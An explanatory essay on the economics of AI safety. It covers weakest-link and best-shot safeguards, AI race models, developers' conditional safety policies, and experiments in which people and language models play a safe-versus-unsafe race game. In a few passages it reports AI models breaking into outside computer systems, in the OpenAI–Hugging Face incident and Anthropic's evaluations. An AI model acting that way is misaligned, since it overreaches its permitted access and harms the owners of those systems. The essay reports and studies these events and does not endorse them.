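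## Which safety measures lose value when rivals adopt them and which gain

Funders can divide up work to avoid crowding into the same area, because one grant can substitute for another. But if a safeguard works only when every developer installs it, leaving it to some of them guarantees that it will fail. So before a developer decides whether to do what its rivals are doing or something else, it needs to know how their efforts combine.

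### Adding up, weakest link and best shot

A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions, as with donations to a lifeboat service. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If each household along a river builds its own stretch of flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and the world needs just one.

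Suppose three developers put 1, 2 and 5 units of effort into a shared benefit. The benefit is 8 if their efforts add up, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule. The table shows how much the benefit grows if one developer adds a unit.

| Who adds a unit | Efforts add up | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer contributing 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The developer contributing 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
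| The developer contributing 5 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the most careful developer would do more good by helping the least careful one than by adding a sixth unit of its own. When total safety is the sum of everyone's efforts, a unit of effort is worth the same whatever other developers do. If returns diminish as the total grows, efforts become substitutes, so each unit is worth less when others do more.

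Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributors provide too little under all three rules, but that the shortfall is much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Someone who holds back on a weakest-link good also reduces their own benefit, so they can't free-ride on other people's efforts. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

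*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same ranking in the laboratory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. But the players moved in sequence, and a player who can see that the others have already contributed to a weakest-link good has no reason to fear wasting money on it. AI developers often have to choose without seeing what their rivals have done.

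### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose *N* developers each decide, at the same time and without talking, whether to produce a best-shot good at a cost of *c*. Each gains *b* if at least one of them produces it. A developer that produces the good gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too. If each developer waits with probability *r*, waiting is worth *b*(1 − *r*^(*N*−1)) on average.

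In an equilibrium where all the developers randomise in the same way, acting and waiting must be equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *r*^(*N*−1)), so *r* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

Nobody acts with probability *r*^*N*, which is

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If the cost is 40% of the benefit, as in the two-developer example, the chance that nobody acts is 0.16 for two developers and about 0.32 for five, and it approaches 0.4 as the group grows. A developer is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there is a 40% chance that all the others will stay idle, however many others there are. In a larger group, each developer must be more likely to stay idle for that chance to remain at 40%. The group is therefore more likely to end up with nothing, even though more of its members would have benefited.

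The same expression appears in the weakest-link case. A developer that expects each rival to act independently with probability *s* gains from acting only if *b* × *s*^(*N*−1) exceeds *c*, so *s* must exceed (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

| Developers | Best shot: chance that each acts | Best shot: chance that nobody acts | Weakest link: confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 40% |
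| 5 | 20% | 32% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 90% |

Larger groups have more trouble providing both kinds of good, but the two goods need different remedies. Naming or paying one volunteer is enough for a best-shot good, while a weakest-link good requires every developer to have good reason to trust all the others. The figures assume that all developers have the same costs and benefits. If one developer obviously gains far more than the rest, it may pay for a best-shot good itself, and the others can count on that.

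### Interdependent security

In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Kunreuther and Heal studied protection that works less well when others are careless. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen the bags it checks in. Screening catches a bomb in one of those bags, but not one in a bag transferred from another airline, because there isn't time to screen transferred bags. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 arrived on a connecting flight.

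An airline that doesn't screen has a probability *p* of losing a plane to a bag it checked in itself, and a probability *q* of passing a bomb to the other airline. An explosion costs *L*, and screening costs *c*. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second explosion would add nothing to the loss. Screening is then worth

- *pL* − *c* if the other airline screens;
- *pL*(1 − *q*) − *c* if it doesn't.

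The value is lower beside a careless airline because some of the planes that screening saves would have blown up anyway.

In their numerical example, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 185. Screening is worth +15 to an airline if the other one screens and −5 if it doesn't. Either both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. A fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening worthwhile even if the other airline didn't screen. Both would then screen, so neither would pay the fine.

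This works because the cost is between 180 and 200. If screening cost 250, the airlines would still be better off if both screened than if neither did, but each would save money by dropping out while the other continued. Knowing that the other was screening would no longer be enough, so they would need a much larger penalty or an enforceable agreement.

Unprotected neighbours reduce the value of protection more in computer networks than among airlines, because a virus can spread to every machine while a bomb explodes only once. With the same numbers and ten computers, an owner would pay up to 200 for protection if the other nine were protected, but only about 77 if none were, compared with 181 for ten airlines. Each unprotected neighbour reduces the value of protection by 10%, so an owner with *k* of them would pay up to 200 × 0.9^*k*. If protection costs 150, seven of the ten owners must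 commit to it before the other three want to follow, but if it costs 100, only three must commit first.

Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* defines the minimum critical coalition as the smallest group that can tip everyone else, and shows that it is also the cheapest such group. Their *You Only Die Once* (2003) gives conditions for such tipping when the members differ from one another, as AI developers do.

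A vaccine protects people from infections they would catch from others, so it is worth most to someone whose neighbours are unvaccinated. If everyone else is immune and the disease has no other source, one more vaccination is pointless. An airline's baggage screening, by contrast, does nothing about bags from careless airlines, so it is worth more when other airlines screen too. AI safety interventions differ in a similar way. A safeguard built into one company's model can't stop misuse of another company's model, but a system that detects disease outbreaks early can help regardless of which model, if any, contributed to the outbreak.

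### Sorting the interventions

The table gives the closest rule for five interventions. Each classification depends on conditions that can change as models improve or companies publish more.

| Intervention | Closest rule | Value of one developer's effort when rivals make the same effort |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment methods, interpretability tools and evaluations | Best shot | Falls |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest link, among comparable models | Rises |
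| Safeguards against biological misuse | Weakest link, among sufficiently capable models | Rises |
| Slowing development | Weakest link | Rises |
| Incident reporting | Mixed | Falls for the same fault, rises for comparisons |

Alignment methods aim to make AI systems do what their makers intend, interpretability tools reveal how a model works internally, and evaluations test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Other developers can copy a published method for much less than it cost to develop, so developing a second version usually adds little. But a published method protects nobody until developers use it. Inventing a technique can therefore be a best-shot good, because only one company has to succeed, even if using it is a weakest-link good, because every company has to do it. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check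 requests and answers for dangerous content, and that some other companies now use similar ones against biological weapons.

Publishing a cheap method can make a weakest-link problem easier to solve. In the computer example, cutting the cost of protection from 150 to 100 reduced the number of owners who had to commit from seven to three. A developer that wants its rivals to be careful may improve safety more by giving away a good safeguard than by slightly improving its own.

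Duplicating a rival's safety research can still be worthwhile if the rival's method might work only on its own models. Suppose the rival's published method has a 30% chance of working on developer A's models. A could build its own version for 4, and would gain 10 from having a method that works. Building it is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. A second laboratory may also discover that a published result is wrong, which matters a great deal if developers are relying on it to judge a model safe. Unpublished work might make one company's models safer, but it doesn't help other companies or change the value of their research.

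Protecting model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, gains value when rivals do it too. Someone who steals weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards, and a thief needs only one good set. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each independently has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41%. If one developer made theft impossible, that chance would fall by 6.6 percentage points. If the other four had already done so, the same upgrade would reduce it by 10 points. If the other four each had a 50% chance of theft, the upgrade would reduce it by only 0.6 points.

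This is less strict than a pure weakest-link rule, under which thieves would always find the least secure company and the upgrade would be useless until everyone made it. Cornes (2007) studies such intermediate "weaker-link" goods, along with "better-shot" goods, and treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes. Developers also have private reasons to guard their weights, which are expensive to produce. If one model is far ahead of the others, thieves can't get an equivalent elsewhere, so its owner's security matters whatever other developers do.

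Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can turn to the least careful developer whose model is capable enough. A careless developer whose model is too weak to help doesn't undermine other developers' safeguards today, but it may once its model improves. One company's safeguards still have some value, because not every would-be attacker will try every model.

Slowing development gains more time when the fastest remaining developer also slows down. Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 20 months. If only the leader pauses for six months, the capability arrives in month 14, a delay of two months. If only the second developer pauses, there is no delay. If both pause, the capability arrives in month 18, a delay of six months. These figures assume that competitors don't speed up in response, though they might well do so.

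A pause can also protect the public from the developer's own systems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: an incident involving its models and Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models) and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). If a developer's systems are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them is useful even if every rival carries on.

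Incident reporting can lose or gain value when rivals also report. The first report of a fault warns everyone, so a tenth report of the same fault adds little, but reports of different faults each add new information. Reports are also complements in one respect, because if only one company reports a problem, nobody can tell whether it is peculiar to that company or common to the industry. Axios notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Together, the two disclosures are much stronger evidence of a general problem than either one alone. Companies may also find it less embarrassing to report when others do.

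### Anthropic's policy on its rivals

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) presented Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks mainly as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this in February with plans that Anthropic intends to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

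Anthropic plans to keep up its "ASL-3" protections, which cover chemical and biological misuse and theft of model weights, whatever its rivals do. It also recommends that the industry adopt stronger security that can withstand attacks by states.

Anthropic's main reason is a weakest-link argument. Total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argues that a single company cannot carry out some measures alone. It introduced ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

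The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.
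- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors makes sense if safety measures are complements, which gain value when rivals adopt them too. Its commitment for when it is ahead fits the exception for a leader whose model has no equivalent, because the leader's own safeguards then largely determine the risk. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. Both also apply only at a very high level of capability. In the version in force from July 2026, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would qualify, for example.

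Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps all three commitments. It also includes a statement, first added in April, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases those commitments don't cover, though this is not a promise to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was never fully unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They see the policy's starting point as the larger change. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them if others were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead.

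In a game with two equilibria, the safeguards developers start with and the evidence they need before changing them could decide the outcome. If every developer begins with strong safeguards and relaxes them only on evidence that others are careless, they can all remain careful. They can all remain careless if they instead begin with weak safeguards and wait for strong evidence that the others are careful. Both policies treat safety as a complement and may even reflect the same preferences.

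Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open about risk. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But they doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, and they would rather it be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They came to view the change more favourably, partly because Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

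*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the updated policy, describes many outsiders as believing that Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such commitments if Anthropic can't keep them. That matters for a weakest-link good, since each developer's willingness to act depends on trusting the others. Anthropic's own account suggests that its example once encouraged other developers to make commitments, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic caused this, and adopting a framework demands much less of a developer than pausing.

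### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the current version in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

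This treats safety as a complement too, since OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous user can go elsewhere. The conditions limit how far one careless developer could lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Overall risk is particularly hard to check, because two lax systems may give attackers more chances than one, and the rival might later tighten its safeguards.

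Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI has since said it is rewriting the framework (The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using it on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model with critical hacking capabilities.

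Google DeepMind made the dependence on others more explicit in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. This is another weakest-link argument for treating safety as a complement. The objection to Anthropic's new starting point also applies here, because if every developer makes its safeguards depend on everyone else's, one of them still has to adopt safeguards before the others do.

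In November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to adopt common limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, and to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Ready to Give Up Superintelligence if Humanity Cannot Control It*, it wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not be commercially disadvantaged. It also pointed out that it had paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September despite the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had therefore been willing to pause alone for a time, but it wanted lasting limits to apply to its rivals too.

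### Matched commitments

A developer can reduce the risk of going first by promising to act if a rival does. In the two-developer example, a developer that promises to install the joint safeguard only if its rival does too will get either 6 or 0, never −4. With the copied test, promising to build a different test is more useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI made matching commitments in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to having such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

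Anthropic didn't make its commitment conditional on OpenAI's, so it presumably thought evaluators worth having even if no rival followed. OpenAI's pledge still adds value, because an evaluator at Anthropic can't inspect what happens inside OpenAI. The evaluators' testing methods are closer to a best-shot good, since one team can develop a good test and share it with the other. But each company has to give its own evaluators access and independence, and a weak arrangement at either would leave that company's models poorly checked.

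Evaluators could also make other matched commitments easier to keep. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it often won't know whether its competitors' safeguards are strong enough to trigger its own obligations. A developer that can't see what its rivals are doing may wait indefinitely for them to become careful, even after they have. Credible outside evaluators at each company could tell the others when it has become careful, if the companies let them publish their findings.

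## How competition between AI developers changes their safety choices

Outside evaluators could tell a developer how careful its rivals are, but the developer would still have to decide whether to be as careful. Precautions take time and can make a product less capable, so a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. The two-developer example left this out, because installing the safeguard reduced a developer's payoff by 4 but never made it less competitive.

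### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first.
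4. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Against a rival that takes no precautions, a team with safety *s* wins with probability (1 − *s*)²/2, so its expected payoff is

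*s*(1 − *s*)² ÷ 2.

This is highest when *s* is 1/3. If the rival chooses 1/2, the best reply is also 1/2, and if the rival is completely safe, the best reply is about 0.82. A team should take some precautions even against a careless rival, since winning is worthless if its system then causes a disaster. It should take more against a careful rival, so precautions here are strategic complements.

With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is

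*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or 1 if that is larger. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. In return, it adds *δ*/*n* to the chance of causing a disaster itself. The formula gives the level at which these effects balance. Safety is higher when capability matters more (a large *μ*), because skimping then gains a team less ground.

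Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table shows the chance of a disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
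| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every column, but knowing more about their own and their rivals' capabilities makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might sometimes do better to keep their progress secret, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Evaluators could avoid part of this problem by reporting on a company's safeguards without revealing how advanced its research is.

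Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not always. When *μ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of a disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### Why nobody stays more careful than the rest

In that race, a careless team endangers people only if it wins. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer uses its technology and that the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. He compares the problem to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

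Let *xᵢ* be how loosely developer *i* restricts its technology, and *F*(*x*) the chance of a catastrophe if *x* is the loosest level anyone chooses. Looser restrictions also make a technology stronger in a Tullock contest with exponent *α*. If winning is worth *πᵢ* and a catastrophe costs everyone 1, developer *i* expects

(1 − *F*(*x*max)) × *πᵢ* × *xᵢ*^*α* ÷ Σ*xⱼ*^*α* − *F*(*x*max).

Suppose developer B's restrictions allow a 10% risk of catastrophe and developer A's would allow only 5%. The overall risk is 10% whether or not A loosens its restrictions to match B's, but loosening them raises A's chance of winning. Any developer more careful than the most careless one has the same incentive, so in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, all developers choose the same restrictions. This holds even if some care much less about winning than others. The developer that most wants to win determines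 how strict the shared restrictions can be.

It may not be strict at all. Suppose two developers both accept a 10% risk of catastrophe, the prize is worth a tenth of what each would lose in a catastrophe, and *α* is 30. If one loosens its restrictions by a tenth and risk rises in proportion, the risk becomes 11%, but that developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%. Its expected payoff rises by about 0.03 times the loss from a catastrophe, so 10% is not an equilibrium. If *α* were 3, the same change would raise its chance of winning only to 57%, and its expected payoff would fall.

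The table shows the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, according to Polborn's formula for this case.

| Developers | *α* = 3 | *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody restricts anything, because a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would fall behind its competitors without reducing the risk. People normally have a strong reason to contribute to a weakest-link good, but here contributing also puts a developer at a disadvantage.

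In this model, the danger is greatest with two developers, as long as neither values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. A single developer would have no reason to take any risk. With more than two, a small lead is less likely to decide the contest, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer, so each has less reason to take risks.

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), suggests the opposite. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put more into speed, so the race becomes faster and riskier. Polborn's two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about what a careless firm gains, but they make it unwise to recommend a particular number of developers based on either one.

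Firms in the newer model may keep racing even when they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe (UChicago Harris, 2026). For example, if a developer would lose 100 in a disaster, and the chance of one is 10% whichever company reaches the goal first, it expects to lose 10 whether it races or stays out, so the danger doesn't affect its choice, however large it is. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, analyses a similar problem between countries.

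In the newer model, however, a single developer has more influence than in Polborn's earlier one. A firm's commitment to move slowly and spend more on safety leads its rivals to slow down too, but only if they believe it. All of them may then end up better off, and the firm's caution is worth more than the harm the firm itself avoids.

### Subsidising a careful developer

A government or charity might try to make the race safer by giving the most careful developer money or cheap computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined when this works. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

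*A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*),

and its performance is *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*. (This *α* measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, and has nothing to do with Polborn's.) The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it doubles the computing power it uses for both purposes, that chance rises to about 91% when *θ* is 0.5 but falls to about 88% when *θ* is 1.5. More generally, cheaper computing power makes identical developers less safe if *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*.

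In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer always makes the outcome safe. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend heavily on safety instead of performance. This depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on that instead.

Smaller subsidies can backfire. Jensen and colleagues looked at what happens when one developer pays half as much as its rival for computing power:

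- If one developer turns computing power into performance more efficiently and *θ* is moderately high, subsidising that developer is the best policy, because a bigger lead lets it relax. At even higher values of *θ*, it is best to subsidise nobody.
- If *θ* is low, helping the more efficient developer can be worse than helping its rival, because the rival falls further behind and cuts corners.
- If one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, subsidising the more worried one is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ just a little, the same subsidy often reduces safety.

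The effect of a subsidy also depends on why a developer is careful. If it fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidising it can push the rival into taking more risks, which the careful developer may be unable to offset. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was safer to subsidise the *less* fearful developer, which then had less need to cut corners. They found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and did not prove them in general. A funder would need to know how far ahead each developer is and how each would respond to a subsidy, as well as which one has better intentions.

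### Races in which developers copy what works

Companies may imitate successful competitors instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in pairs for a prize and tend to imitate whoever does best. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. An unsafe developer works faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

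Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize matters far more than any profit along the way. If everyone is unsafe, they win prizes 1.5 times as often but keep each one only if they avoid a setback, which has probability *p*. Safety is better for the group if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* must be above one third.

Imitation favours safety only when *p* is much higher. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half the prize against another unsafe one, or 1.5 prizes in total. A safe developer gets half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. When the two types are equally common, unsafe developers therefore do better unless

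1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*) < 0.5,

which requires *p* to be above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers learn to be unsafe even though they would all gain from being safe. Han and colleagues find that regulation helps in this range but can do harm below it, where the extra speed is worth the risk. If the prize is so distant that everyday profits matter more, safe developers do much better.

### An experiment with people

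*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a similar race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company and choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half.

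An unsafe move also paid more straight away. A safe move earned 1 if the other player was safe too and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe move earned 2.4 and 2 in the same cases. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100, or each player got 50 if they tied. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

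The table works out what a player could expect from a nine-round race by always making the same move.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, always playing safe does better than always playing unsafe against a safe rival, but not against an unsafe one. Players can also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes restraint harder to sustain because one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even at the highest risk level, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and is worth about 99 on average.

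Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, differed significantly from the other two, though their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

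They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just made one. For someone who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, that means being unsafe about 70% of the time. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of an unsafe move by about a third. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

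The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. In a simpler analysis that ignored how position interacts with recent moves, players who were *ahead* were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this could easily be chance. The effect of the opponent's last move was more consistent, but it shrank and narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance. That analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and these differences may explain part of the apparent imitation.

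### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had acted unsafely 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

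GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but the average doesn't show how much players' moves varied. Pham and colleagues grouped players by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Replacing people with copies of one model could therefore make a race more predictable without making it safer.

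The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the distance between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described an executive who liked taking large risks, the pattern reversed, and it acted unsafely 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

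It isn't clear that the models were keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices could also depend on irrelevant details. Telling a different story about the same game changed its behaviour in six comparisons when the letter P stood for a safe move, but had no effect when Q did.

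Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often participants played unsafely when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. With typical settings, their evolutionary model of the game predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98% to 2% between those levels. The model matched the data better once they assumed that players make many random choices and respond only weakly to payoffs.

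### From games to companies

These games show that competition alone can make people careless. The participants had no investors, no national rival and no belief that their own company was the most responsible one, yet they often took risks that were likely to lose them the prize. The experiment also gives some reason to expect that one developer's carelessness will encourage another's.

We can infer much less from the experiment about how often real companies will cut corners. Participants were individuals playing for small sums, and a setback harmed only the player who caused it. A company whose product could hurt millions of outsiders would bear a smaller share of the damage, which should make it more reckless. But it also has regulators, employees and a reputation to consider.

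OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in 2026 is a useful test of Polborn's model, because no developer in the model's equilibrium would pause alone. OpenAI acted after its own systems had taken part in a break-in, and a company usually suffers more from harm it causes itself than from harm a rival causes. Polborn leaves out that difference by assuming that a catastrophe harms everyone equally. His model is therefore a better guide to dangers that would hit all developers together than to accidents traceable to one of them.

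### Safety as a selling point

In all these races, precautions make a company less competitive. But some customers may prefer a safer product. Offering something rivals don't, which economists call product differentiation, lets a company compete with them less directly and charge more.

Suppose two companies compete for 100 customers. Thirty of the customers, such as hospitals and banks, buy only from a careful company. They pay 2 each if only one company is careful and 1 each if both are. The other 70 pay 1 each and prefer a careless company's product because it is more powerful. If both companies are careful or both are careless, they split their customers equally.

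| | Rival careless | Rival careful |
|---|---|---|
| Company careless | 35 | 70 |
| Company careful | 60 | 50 |

Being careful raises a company's payoff by 25 when its rival is careless and lowers it by 20 when its rival is careful. Safety has therefore become a strategic substitute, so in equilibrium one company is careful and the other isn't. This happens whenever between 20% and 50% of customers insist on safety. If fewer do, both companies are careless, and if more do, both are careful.

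A real company would have to persuade customers that its product is safer, which is difficult if customers can't test it or if rivals make the same claims. Customers also pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A bank may pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't give its clients illegal advice, but it has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

A profitable reputation for safety may not protect the public. In the example, the careless company keeps 70 of the 100 customers. If the least careful developer determines the risk to everyone, as in Polborn's model, the careful company earns 25 more but the risk stays the same. For harms that fall on a product's own users, however, the careful company's 30 customers are safer.

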